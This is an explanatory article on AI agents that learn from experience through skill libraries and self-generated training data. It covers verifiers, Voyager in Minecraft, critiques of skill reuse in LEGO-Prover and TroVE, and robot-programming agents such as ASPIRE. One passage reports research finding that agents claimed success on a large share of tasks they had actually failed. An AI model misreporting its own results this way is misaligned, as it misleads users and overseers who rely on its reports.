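# Skill Libraries and Self-Generated Training Data in AI Agents That Learn from Experience

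## How an agent can learn from its own experience

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The actions may be clicks on a web page, commands on a computer, moves in a game or motions of a robot arm. An agent learns from experience when its own attempts at tasks change how it handles later tasks.

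Most agents don't learn from their own experience by default. Training fixes the numbers inside the network, called weights, before the agent goes to work, and the record of a session usually disappears when the session ends. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, point out that an agent which has just solved a task therefore has to work out the same routine from scratch the next time. Since about 2023, researchers have built many agents that do keep something from their experience. Some save working programs or written instructions for later use. Others train on self-generated data, meaning records of the agent's own attempts, or of attempts at tasks that a model wrote, instead of human demonstrations.

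### The learning loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same cycle. Take an agent whose job is to file travel claims on a company's website:

1. The agent attempts a claim, clicking and typing its way through the form.
2. The surrounding software records the trajectory: what the agent observed, what it did and how the attempt ended.
3. A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. This may be a program that looks for the claim in the company's database, a second model that reads the screenshots, or a person.
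4. The system keeps something from the attempt.
5. On the next claim the agent acts differently because of what the system kept.

For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) writes the trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where oᵢ is what the browser shows at step i, aᵢ is the action, and rᵢ is the reasoning the model wrote for choosing it. The browser produces oᵢ₊₁ from oᵢ and aᵢ.

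### Code, text and weights

The system can keep what it learns in three forms. One is code. The travel-claim agent might save a function that takes a date, an amount and a receipt and carries out all the clicks. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, also saves code. Anyone can rerun and test the function, but it may break when the company redesigns the form.

The agent might instead save text, such as a note to save the draft before attaching the receipt because the form otherwise clears itself. A note is more likely than a script to remain useful after a redesign. But it depends on the model reading it and applying it sensibly, and there is no direct way to test it. The usual evidence that a note helps is that later tasks go better.

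The third possibility is to change the model's weights, which produces no readable record of what the agent learned. Developers train the model on the successful trajectory so that the same actions become more probable in similar situations. Often they train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original network unchanged.

Researchers have called all of these "skills", which makes the literature confusing. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, went through 124 papers and found six senses of the word:

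| Sense of "skill" | Editable without retraining | Usable with another model | Means of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | yes | if the other model can run the same code | tests, trial runs |
| Short written lesson | yes | yes | indirectly, by later success |
| SKILL.md package (a folder of instructions, with optional scripts) | yes | yes | tests for the scripts, a judge for the text |
| Ability in the weights | no | only with a compatible base model | observing behavior |
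| Saved trajectory | partly | yes | indirectly |
| Label stating what an agent can do | partly | yes | none |

Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, distinguish five senses of learning from experience in robotics and conclude that only code improves itself without further training. That conclusion seems too strong outside robotics, since Li's survey includes many systems that rewrite their own instructions after a failure without changing their weights.

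From here on, a skill is a reusable procedure stored outside the model, as code or as written instructions. A skill library stores skills and provides a way to find the right one. A saved trajectory isn't a skill, because it only records one attempt. An ordinary tool, such as a search engine supplied by a developer, isn't one either. According to Li, the same Python function is a tool if someone else supplies and maintains it, but a skill if the agent proposed it and keeps revising it.

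### Changing the weights or changing the library

A little notation makes the choice clearer. An agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Write θ for the weights and L for the library. At each step the agent picks an action a according to

a ~ π_θ(a | x, c), where c = Retrieve(x, L).

Here x is the current observation plus the task and the history so far, and c is what the system fetched from the library for this situation, if anything. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up the problem in almost this form in *ENGRAM*. The agent's behavior depends on x, θ and L. The world supplies x, so learning has to change θ or L.

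An agent can change its weights θ through training or its skill library L through editing. The simplest form of training lowers the average of −log π_θ(a | x, c) over the recorded steps, which raises the probability of the recorded actions. Editing the library means adding, revising, merging or deleting skills. This changes the policy even when θ is frozen, because the model receives a different c. *Memento-Skills* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and learns only by editing the library. Its agent reads a skill, acts on it, and writes an improved version back.

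The two routes differ a good deal in practice.

Editing a skill library takes about as much work as saving a file, while training the model needs hardware and a batch of examples. But the library adds computation later, because the model has to read the retrieved text every time it uses it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists fast operation without lookups and good generalization across tasks among the advantages of storing knowledge in the model's weights.

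**Speed of learning.** An agent can use a new skill on its next task. Training usually happens in rounds, and Badhe and colleagues argue that the software and office conventions agents deal with change too quickly for those rounds to keep up. One exception is the agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), which writes experience into a small adapter while it is still working on the task.

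**Readability.** A person can open a skill and read it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which would be hard to locate in a network's weights. The survey gives this difficulty, along with that of deleting and updating information, as the reason most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

A developer can delete an unwanted skill or restore its old version. Li describes a system, PSN, that automatically reverses a change to its skill library if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. But according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a fact can't be deleted from a weight matrix the way a row can be deleted from a data store, and there are still no methods for tracing a behavior to one weight update and reverting only that update.

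Yang and colleagues measured both ways of learning on the same tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| What the agent used | Tasks solved | Tokens read per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records, original weights | 82.1% | 81,000 | 44 s |
| Trained weights, no stored records | 85.1% | 36,000 | 61 s |
| Trained weights, with records where they still help | 90.3% | 47,000 | 66 s |

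Training cut the amount the agents read by more than half, but the trained agents took more time. The combination solved the most tasks. A stronger teacher model supplied some of the demonstrations in these experiments, so the scores overstate what the small model could have learned from its own attempts alone.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that training a model on a record does not guarantee that the weights have absorbed it, so discarding the record afterwards can lower performance. The researchers used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several documents. They started with 600 stored records, nearly all from the benchmark's own answers, and a model already trained on them. With every record available, the model scored 71.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Removing 587 records straight after training lowered the score to 66.8. The researchers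 then tried instead removing records only for those kinds of question where the trained model, working without them, had passed a test against the original model working with them. This removed 331 records and left the score at 70.9.

### Two older ideas

The skill library has a precursor in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines *options*, which let an agent choose among long courses of action as well as single movements. An option consists of a set of situations in which it is available, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an option for opening a door is available when there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. Two options in sequence make a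 new option, and a single action is an option that lasts one step.

A coded skill has much the same parts, with a description of when to use it, a body and an end. According to Li, the difference is that people can read an agent skill, the agent can edit it after deployment, a verifier can reject it and other agents can use it.

Learning by updating an agent's weights goes back to training a model on its own successful outputs. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. A 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger trained to answer directly.

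Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled up a similar method on mathematics and programming problems. In each round training raises

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ],

where x is now a problem, y is the model's solution and r is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. The failures are multiplied by zero and drop out, which is all that "filtering" means. Their models gained more from this than from solutions written by humans, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

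The formula also shows where the method runs dry. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing, so the model can get stuck on the easy part of its training set. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the right answer, asking it for reasoning that led there, and training on the result as if there had been no hint. When Singh and colleagues tried the trick in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions that had the right answer and wrong reasoning. These pass the filter like any others. (Repeated training on a model's own output carries a further risk, model collapse, in which the model gradually degrades.)

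### Why the verifier matters

Whether the system changes θ or L, it learns from the attempts that the verifier accepts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 40 succeed, and the verifier accepts 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The system then stores 38 successes and 6 failures, so about 14% of its 44 records are wrong.

Those 6 do lasting harm because an agent that stores them in a library will retrieve them as advice for similar tasks, and an agent that trains on them becomes more likely to take the wrong actions.

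The share of bad records also depends on the agent. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, and the verifier accepts a fraction s of the successes and f of the failures, the share of stored records that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If the same verifier checks harder tasks, where only 10 attempts in 100 succeed, it accepts an average of 9.5 successes and 9 failures. Almost half of what the system stores is then wrong, even though the verifier's error rates have not changed. This is a problem because an agent has the most to learn from hard tasks.

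Researchers evaluate verifiers by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded (38 of 44 in the first example, or 86%), and recall is the share of real successes that the verifier accepts (95%). Lù and colleagues consider precision more important for training on filtered successes. They asked experts to label 1,302 trajectories of web agents and compared the labels with the verdicts of twelve AI judges, none of which reached 70% precision. Hand-written rules had 83.8% precision but recognized only 55.9% of the successes, often because an agent had reached the goal in a way the rule's author had not foreseen.

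Newer judges are more cautious about calling an attempt successful. On the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that language-model judges have 77–89% precision but only 35–65% recall. An agent that filters its attempts with such a judge gets cleaner training data but loses at least a third of its successes.

There is some direct evidence that better verifiers make better agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, first found that AI judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of 931 smartphone trajectories, depending on the judge. They then trained the same phone-operating model four times by reinforcement learning and changed only the source of the reward:

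| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The agents rank in the same order as their verifiers' accuracy, and a gap of about six points in accuracy corresponds to a gap of nearly fifteen points in tasks solved. The last two verifiers are equally accurate, and the one with higher precision produced the better agent. This is consistent with the idea that accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes. The evidence is thin, because the last column shows each agent at its best point in training, and those two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

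The easiest verifier to use is the agent's own report that it has finished, but this report is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with actual outcomes in thousands of simulated customer-service and app-use tasks. In some customer-service settings, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the attempts they had failed. In another, where the simulated customer could also act on the system, the figure was 3%. AI judges caught few of the false claims because they tended to trust a confident closing message. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83, but such a detector needs calibrating for each kind of task.

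## Voyager: a Minecraft agent that saves its own code

Minecraft is a game set in a world of blocks, which players dig up, turn into tools and build with. The game has no fixed goal, but players must make some tools before others. They need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond. Voyager is an agent that plays by writing programs, and it keeps the programs that work. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds the agent on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model whose weights the researchers could not change. In the notation used above, θ stays fixed and everything the agent learns goes into the library L.

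### How Voyager works

At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 proposes a task in a short phrase, such as "Mine 3 wood logs". The general aim is to discover "as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4's prompt lists what the agent is carrying, which blocks and creatures are nearby, and which tasks the agent has completed or failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds answers to questions about the game. Wang and colleagues call this component the automatic curriculum, because it is meant to keep tasks just within the agent's reach. In a desert, for example, it might propose collecting sand and cactus before iron.

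The curriculum prompt also excludes placing, building, planting and trading tasks, because Voyager's verifier cannot judge whether they succeeded. Voyager receives its surroundings only as text, so it cannot check whether a torch is in the right place or a hole has the right shape.

In response to a second prompt, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function to perform the task. The function controls the game through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft bots, and helper functions the researchers built on it. For example, `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` finds three stone blocks within 32 blocks of the agent, walks to them and collects them. The prompt includes five programs from the skill library and an instruction to write generic code, since later functions will build on this one.

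The first version often fails, so Voyager runs the program and passes the results back to GPT-4 for repair. Some feedback is error messages from the code interpreter. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an "acacia axe", got an error because no such item exists, and rewrote it to craft a wooden axe. Other feedback comes from the game, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 gets four rounds per task. If they all fail, Voyager records the failure and gets a different task from the curriculum.

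The verifier is another GPT-4 prompt, called the critic. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run, and returns whether the task succeeded, with advice if it failed. Its evidence is often indirect. The examples in its prompt treat rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that it ate, although the bar would also be full if the agent had never been hungry.

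When the critic accepts an attempt, Voyager stores the program as a skill. GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager embeds this suggestion together with the latest game feedback and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

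### One skill from proposal to reuse

The paper's appendix includes enough prompts and code to trace how Voyager handles the wooden pickaxe task. These are worked examples and don't come from the log of a single run.

1. The curriculum proposes "Craft a wooden pickaxe".
2. GPT-4 writes a function and Voyager runs it. The agent ends up with a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe.
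3. The critic returns a failure and advises using three planks and two sticks at the crafting table.
4. GPT-4 revises the function, the agent gets its pickaxe, and the critic accepts. Voyager stores the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.
5. Later the agent has to mine cobblestone. Retrieval puts `craftWoodenPickaxe` into the prompt, and GPT-4 writes `mineCobblestone`, which looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory. If there isn't one, it calls `craftWoodenPickaxe(bot)`. Then it equips the pickaxe, finds stone and mines eight blocks.

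Several other skills in the appendix follow the same pattern. The one for smelting iron calls a skill that makes a furnace, and the one for fishing calls a skill that makes a rod.

The printed code also shows how narrow these skills can be. `smeltFiveRawIron` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0` have their quantities written into the code, despite the instruction to be generic. `craftWoodenPlanks` also has a bug. It checks which kind of log the agent is carrying and, if there is none, calls another skill to fetch one. But it never repeats the check, so it then tries to craft planks of an undefined type. The function only works if the agent already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic approved it. The critic evaluates only one outcome in one situation, so a program can pass with a broken branch that fails when a later skill relies on it.

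### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agent designs. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past failures, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. All three were built for text tasks, so the researchers adapted them to Minecraft and told them to explore and collect as many items as possible. Each agent had three runs of 160 rounds. In each round, the model made one attempt to write or repair code.

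Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as its nearest competitor, and traveled 2.3 times as far. AutoGPT collected between 11 and 25 kinds of item per run, while ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five. The next table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of tool, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
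|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| Reflexion | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The paper reports that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier agents, but the skill library had little to do with this. Without the library, Voyager reached wooden tools nearly as fast and stone tools slightly sooner. The library first helped with iron tools, where it saved about eight rounds, though the runs varied by about that much. Only the full system made a diamond tool, and it did so once.

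Removing or replacing the other parts one at a time hurt performance more. Replacing the automatic curriculum with a random choice among 101 items cut the number of items discovered by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent had the tools for them. A fixed sequence of tasks written by hand also did worse than the automatic curriculum. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

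Removing the critic cut discoveries by 73%, more than removing error messages or game feedback did. Part of this drop is probably due to the budget of 160 rounds, because without a critic to end a task early, Voyager spends four rounds on every task and can attempt only 40. Wang and colleagues give no percentage for removing the skill library, reporting only that an agent without one tends to level off late in the run.

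### Four new tasks in a new world

Tasks the agent hasn't seen are a better test of the library. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put the agent in a new world and gave it four such tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
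| AutoGPT | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

ReAct and Reflexion failed every attempt. Voyager without its library succeeded in 11 of 12, so on these tasks the library improved the agent's speed much more than its ability to succeed. The library cut the rounds needed by between a fifth and a half, an average of about 11 rounds per task. An exploration run takes 160 rounds. If the library came from one such run, the agent would need to complete about 15 tasks of this kind to save as many rounds as it took to build the library.

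AutoGPT gained more from the library, going from no successes to 4 in 12 attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that the skills can help an agent other than the one that wrote them. But AutoGPT with the library still did far worse than Voyager without it, which shows how much the rest of Voyager matters.

### Limits, and two successors

All of these results depend on a generous control interface. A single call to `mineBlock` finds the block, walks to it and digs it out, and an agent that dies comes back nearby with its inventory intact. Because of this interface, Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from screen images, a harder setting that SIMA 2 later attempted. The experiments also used only three runs per condition, which can show that Voyager beats ReAct but give little evidence about a difference of a few rounds.

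The models also made factual errors about the game. The curriculum sometimes proposed a "copper sword", which didn't exist in the game at the time, and GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, though cobblestone doesn't burn. The critic made mistakes too, such as not recognizing spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the skill library, but its agent starts with 40 basic skills and 183 composite ones instead of learning them. The composite skills check their own prerequisites, so `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe` if the agent has no iron pickaxe. A small model is sufficient because it only has to plan and to pick a skill from the five that retrieval returns. Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 390,000 questions and answers about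 Minecraft.

Odyssey's library obtained a diamond within 15 minutes in all 120 test runs. The researchers also reran Voyager, but with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. Both agents defeated a single zombie in every run, but Odyssey's called its model 10 times on average and Voyager 67 times. Against three zombies at once, Voyager won 2 of 3 runs and Odyssey won 1 of 8. Without the library, the small model could hardly write working code. Odyssey therefore shows that a good library can make up for a weak model, but not whether an agent can write such a library for itself.

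*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave screenshots to the curriculum, the code writer and the critic. This let the agent attempt and check building tasks, which Voyager's prompt had excluded. In a test of five structures, from a simple pole to a working portal, the agent made ten attempts at each. The critic approved 20 of the 50 attempts, and a manual check confirmed 18 of them. Both mistakes were among the four pyramids the critic had approved. In normal operation, Voyager would have saved the code for both failed pyramids as skills.

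Screenshots made no clear difference to collecting resources, but switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o made the results worse. With GPT-4o and no screenshots, the agent took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with the 6 that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-4, and it reached iron in only two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited the older model better.

### Do agents reuse what they store?

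The case for a skill library depends on the agent reusing skills in later tasks. Wang and colleagues measured whether retrieval finds the right skill, but did not count how often new programs called old ones. Other researchers have counted reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems that solve mathematics problems. Each system's paper had reported higher accuracy than comparable systems without a library.

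LEGO-Prover translates English proofs into a formal language that a program called Isabelle can check. As it works, it builds a library of lemmas, which are small proven results that may help to prove others. One part of the system, the prover, writes proofs using lemmas retrieved from the library. Another part, the evolver, runs alongside it and keeps proving and rewriting lemmas for the library.

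Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released for the problems it solved, looking for lemmas reused across solutions. They searched for the exact text of each lemma, then for its name alone in case the model had reworded the rest. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the prover's prompt in a successful attempt. One appeared word for word in two solutions, six did by name, and none appeared in three.

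TroVE writes short Python programs to solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. It attempts each problem 15 times, five times without the library, five times by writing a new helper function and five times by importing an existing one. It then chooses an answer by majority vote. Its logs were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it again. After 3,201 problems, the libraries held only 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

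The researchers also checked whether the library helped in some less visible way. In a small test of LEGO-Prover, with 12 problems and two trials, they gave each problem its own database so that nothing could carry over, and the system solved only one fewer problem. For TroVE, they turned off importing and kept the total at 15 attempts. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, for instance from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

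LEGO-Prover's lemmas might still help the prover even if it never copies them. Its developers had argued that many are useful as examples to imitate. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this with three newer models. It measured what share of a lemma's text would have to change for the lemma to appear, in order, inside a finished proof. For comparison, it did the same for lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved for that problem.

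Retrieved lemmas resembled the proofs more closely than the other lemmas did, so the prover was making some use of them. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two different proofs. LEGO-Prover seems to break each problem into steps by writing lemmas that help with only that problem, which doesn't require a library.

### What else explained the gains

In their first paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the scores had been raised by self-correction in LEGO-Prover and majority voting in TroVE, rather than by the libraries. In their second paper, they give a simpler explanation for LEGO-Prover's scores, which is that it uses more computation. Its developers had compared it with a baseline called Draft-Sketch-Prove, which translates the proof directly, and had allowed both the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times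 as much computation, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The last two rows cover only subsets of the problems because the models were expensive to run, so the rows aren't comparable with one another. Within each row, LEGO-Prover has little or no advantage once the two systems are compared at equal cost.

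TroVE's advantage over a simpler baseline also nearly disappeared when both had the same number of attempts. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy on MATH, against 12% for the baseline, which writes programs without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that 12% was about what the baseline scores with one attempt per problem, whereas TroVE had 15. With 15 attempts and the same voting rule, the baseline reached 24%. TroVE scored 22% when the researchers reran it and 25% after they fixed an error in how it selected answers. The remaining one-point difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tested only one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama.

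### Whether the finding applies to Minecraft

Shared code is probably more useful in Minecraft than in MATH. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its problems are too varied for shared functions to help, and that Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the problems have in common. Minecraft tasks overlap heavily by design. Almost everything past the first few minutes needs a pickaxe, and almost everything made of iron needs a furnace. The skills in Voyager's appendix do call one another.

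Wang and colleagues' comparison on new tasks is also fairer than the original tests of LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Voyager used the same model, critic and limit of 50 rounds with and without its library, so extra attempts can't explain why the library helped. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the library adds five programs to the prompt, which makes each round longer, and the rounds used to build the library aren't counted.

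Even so, the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 benefits from calling the saved skills or from imitating their code. GPT-4 sees the full code of the five retrieved skills, and it may be copying how they use the Mineflayer interface without calling them. If so, a few good examples might help as much as a growing library.

The closest thing to a count of Voyager's skill reuse comes from *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran an adapted version of Voyager in Crafter, a simpler survival game modeled on Minecraft, and mapped which stored functions call which others. The longest chain of calls averaged 5.7 functions, so some skills did build on earlier ones. But the map's density, the share of all possible calls between functions that were actually present, was only 0.0005, which Huang and colleagues interpret as little reuse.

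That number is hard to interpret without the size of the library, because the count of possible calls grows with the square of the number of functions. A library of 200 functions has this density if one in ten calls another, and a library of 1,000 has it if half of them do. The adaptation also put Voyager at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues did not let agents return to the same situation and retry, which Voyager's repair loop depends on. Voyager's library also grew too large for the model to read, and after that the library stopped changing.

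Other agents vary widely in how often they reuse skills. DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own functions, had the best reported score of its time on a benchmark for general assistants, but its developers found that it rarely reused those functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that extra computation explains this score too. By contrast, *SkillAny* (2026) reports that a web agent called retrieved skills in 31–56% of its steps, depending on the website. Tasks on one website share menus and forms, much as tasks in Minecraft share tools. Low reuse is therefore not universal among agents that write code, and the overlap between tasks probably explains much of the difference.

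The choice of model also affects how large a skill library grows and how often the agent uses it. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o saved more skills and used them less. Many of GPT-4o's skills were specific to one task, much like Voyager's `smeltFiveRawIron`.

One remedy is to have the system rewrite its library instead of only adding to it. Huang and colleagues' own agent, SpeedRunner, does this with a coding model that reads the records after every ten episodes and moves repeated code into shared functions. In Crafter, its library had a density of 0.149, and the agent made more progress than Voyager. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, its success rate rose from about 67% without skills to nearly 100%, and it wrote about an eighth as much text per episode. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, a 2024 system, periodically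 turns recurring robot code into new functions and rewrites its stored demonstrations to use them, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Researchers have since measured reuse in robot programs as well, in ASPIRE and ReSkill.

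## ASPIRE and ReSkill: robots run by programs that agents write

Trial and error is harder for a robot than for an agent in Minecraft. The robot has to find objects in camera images, its grip can slip, and after a failure somebody usually has to put everything back. In 2026 several research groups nevertheless built coding agents that write robot programs, test them and save what works.

### How a program moves a robot

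The programs are mostly ordinary Python that calls functions supplied by the developers. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave their agent nine such functions for one arm. They include functions for taking a picture, converting a pixel into a position in space with a depth camera, moving the gripper, closing it, and lowering it until a sensor registers contact. A program to pick up a cup might take a picture, find the patch with the cup's color, convert it into a position, move the open gripper there and close it. If the gripper closes completely, it has missed the cup, and the program can try again.

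This approach goes back to Code as Policies, a 2023 system in which a language model wrote Python to locate objects, do the geometry and move the arm. Talwar and colleagues point out that the model could not debug its own code. Lifelong Robot Library Learning added a skill library in 2024, but Jena and colleagues list it as tested only in simulation. The 2026 agents also run their programs, examine the failures and fix the code.

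A language model could instead choose every movement while the robot works, but this is slow because the robot has to wait for each response. A finished program avoids that wait. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, choosing a robot's movements. Each call took 11.5–18.6 seconds on average, and waiting for the model made up about 95% or more of the estimated running time.

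### ASPIRE: another agent has to reproduce the repair

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use a coordinator that picks tasks and assigns each one to a coding agent. While a program runs, the software logs every call to a perception, planning or movement function, with its inputs, its result and images from just before and after. One of their simulated household tasks, picking up a radio, shows how a failure becomes a skill:

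1. The program finds the radio on a table, but the robot never reaches it.
2. The log shows that the camera functions worked and that navigation kept returning a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a point within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions.
3. The agent adds a routine that tries other directions of approach, and the robot picks up the radio.
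4. The agent reports the failure, the repair and a proposed skill: if planning fails near an obstacle, try other angles before looking and grasping again.
5. A fresh verifier agent receives the proposed skill and attempts the same task from several starting positions. The coordinator stores the skill only if the verifier reproduces the success and the code uses only permitted functions.

ASPIRE stores each skill as a page of advice, sometimes with a code sketch, whereas Voyager stored functions that other functions could call. ASPIRE's check is stricter than Voyager's, which approved a program after a single success. However, the verifier's success doesn't prove that the skill helped, because the underlying model might have been able to do the task without it. ASPIRE also checks each skill only once, on the task it came from. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that entries may later become outdated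 or misleading.

When repairs stall, ASPIRE uses evolutionary search. The agent writes several different programs, runs them all, and bases the next batch on the three best programs so far and the records of what still fails.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in three simulators. They compared ASPIRE with CaP-Agent0, a coding agent from *CaP-X* (2026) that writes a new program for every trial and can retry during the test. ASPIRE writes one program per task, except on BEHAVIOR-1K, where it writes the program in blocks as the robot proceeds.

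| Simulated benchmark | Tasks | ASPIRE trials per task | CaP-Agent0 | ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro (tabletop tasks with changed positions or goals) | 60 | 50 | 18% | 72% |
| Robosuite (one- and two-armed handling) | 7 | 100 | 68% | 81% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (household errands) | 2 | 25 | 64% | 88% |

Detailed logs account for much of the LIBERO-Pro result. With neither the logs nor evolutionary search, success was 14%. The logs and the repairs they made possible raised it to 62%, and the search added another ten points.

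A separate experiment tested the skill library. ASPIRE collected skills on up to 90 short tasks, then wrote programs for 20 longer ones without debugging. Over 50 simulated trials per task, the programs succeeded 4.7% of the time with an empty library, 13.7% with skills from 25 tasks, 21.5% with skills from 50 tasks and 30.5% with skills from all 90.

Success on some tasks fell sharply as the library grew, even though the average rose. On one version of a task with soup and tomato sauce, success was 78% with an empty library, 2% with skills from 50 tasks and 70% with skills from 90. The drop could be negative transfer, in which a stored skill makes performance worse than having no skill. It could also come from one badly written program, because ASPIRE wrote only one program for each task and library size and used it in all 50 trials. The steady rise in the average across 20 tasks is better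 evidence of the library's effect.

A skill library can improve results less when the model is stronger. Starting with an empty library, ASPIRE reached a success rate of 56% with Opus 4.6 and 99% with Opus 5.5 on ten LIBERO-Pro tasks, with 50 simulated trials per task. Stored skills could hardly have raised the 99% rate, though they might have made the work cheaper.

Lu and colleagues also gave an agent three skills learned in simulation and had it program a real two-armed robot. The robot's arms and control functions differed from the simulated ones. The agent still had to debug on the robot.

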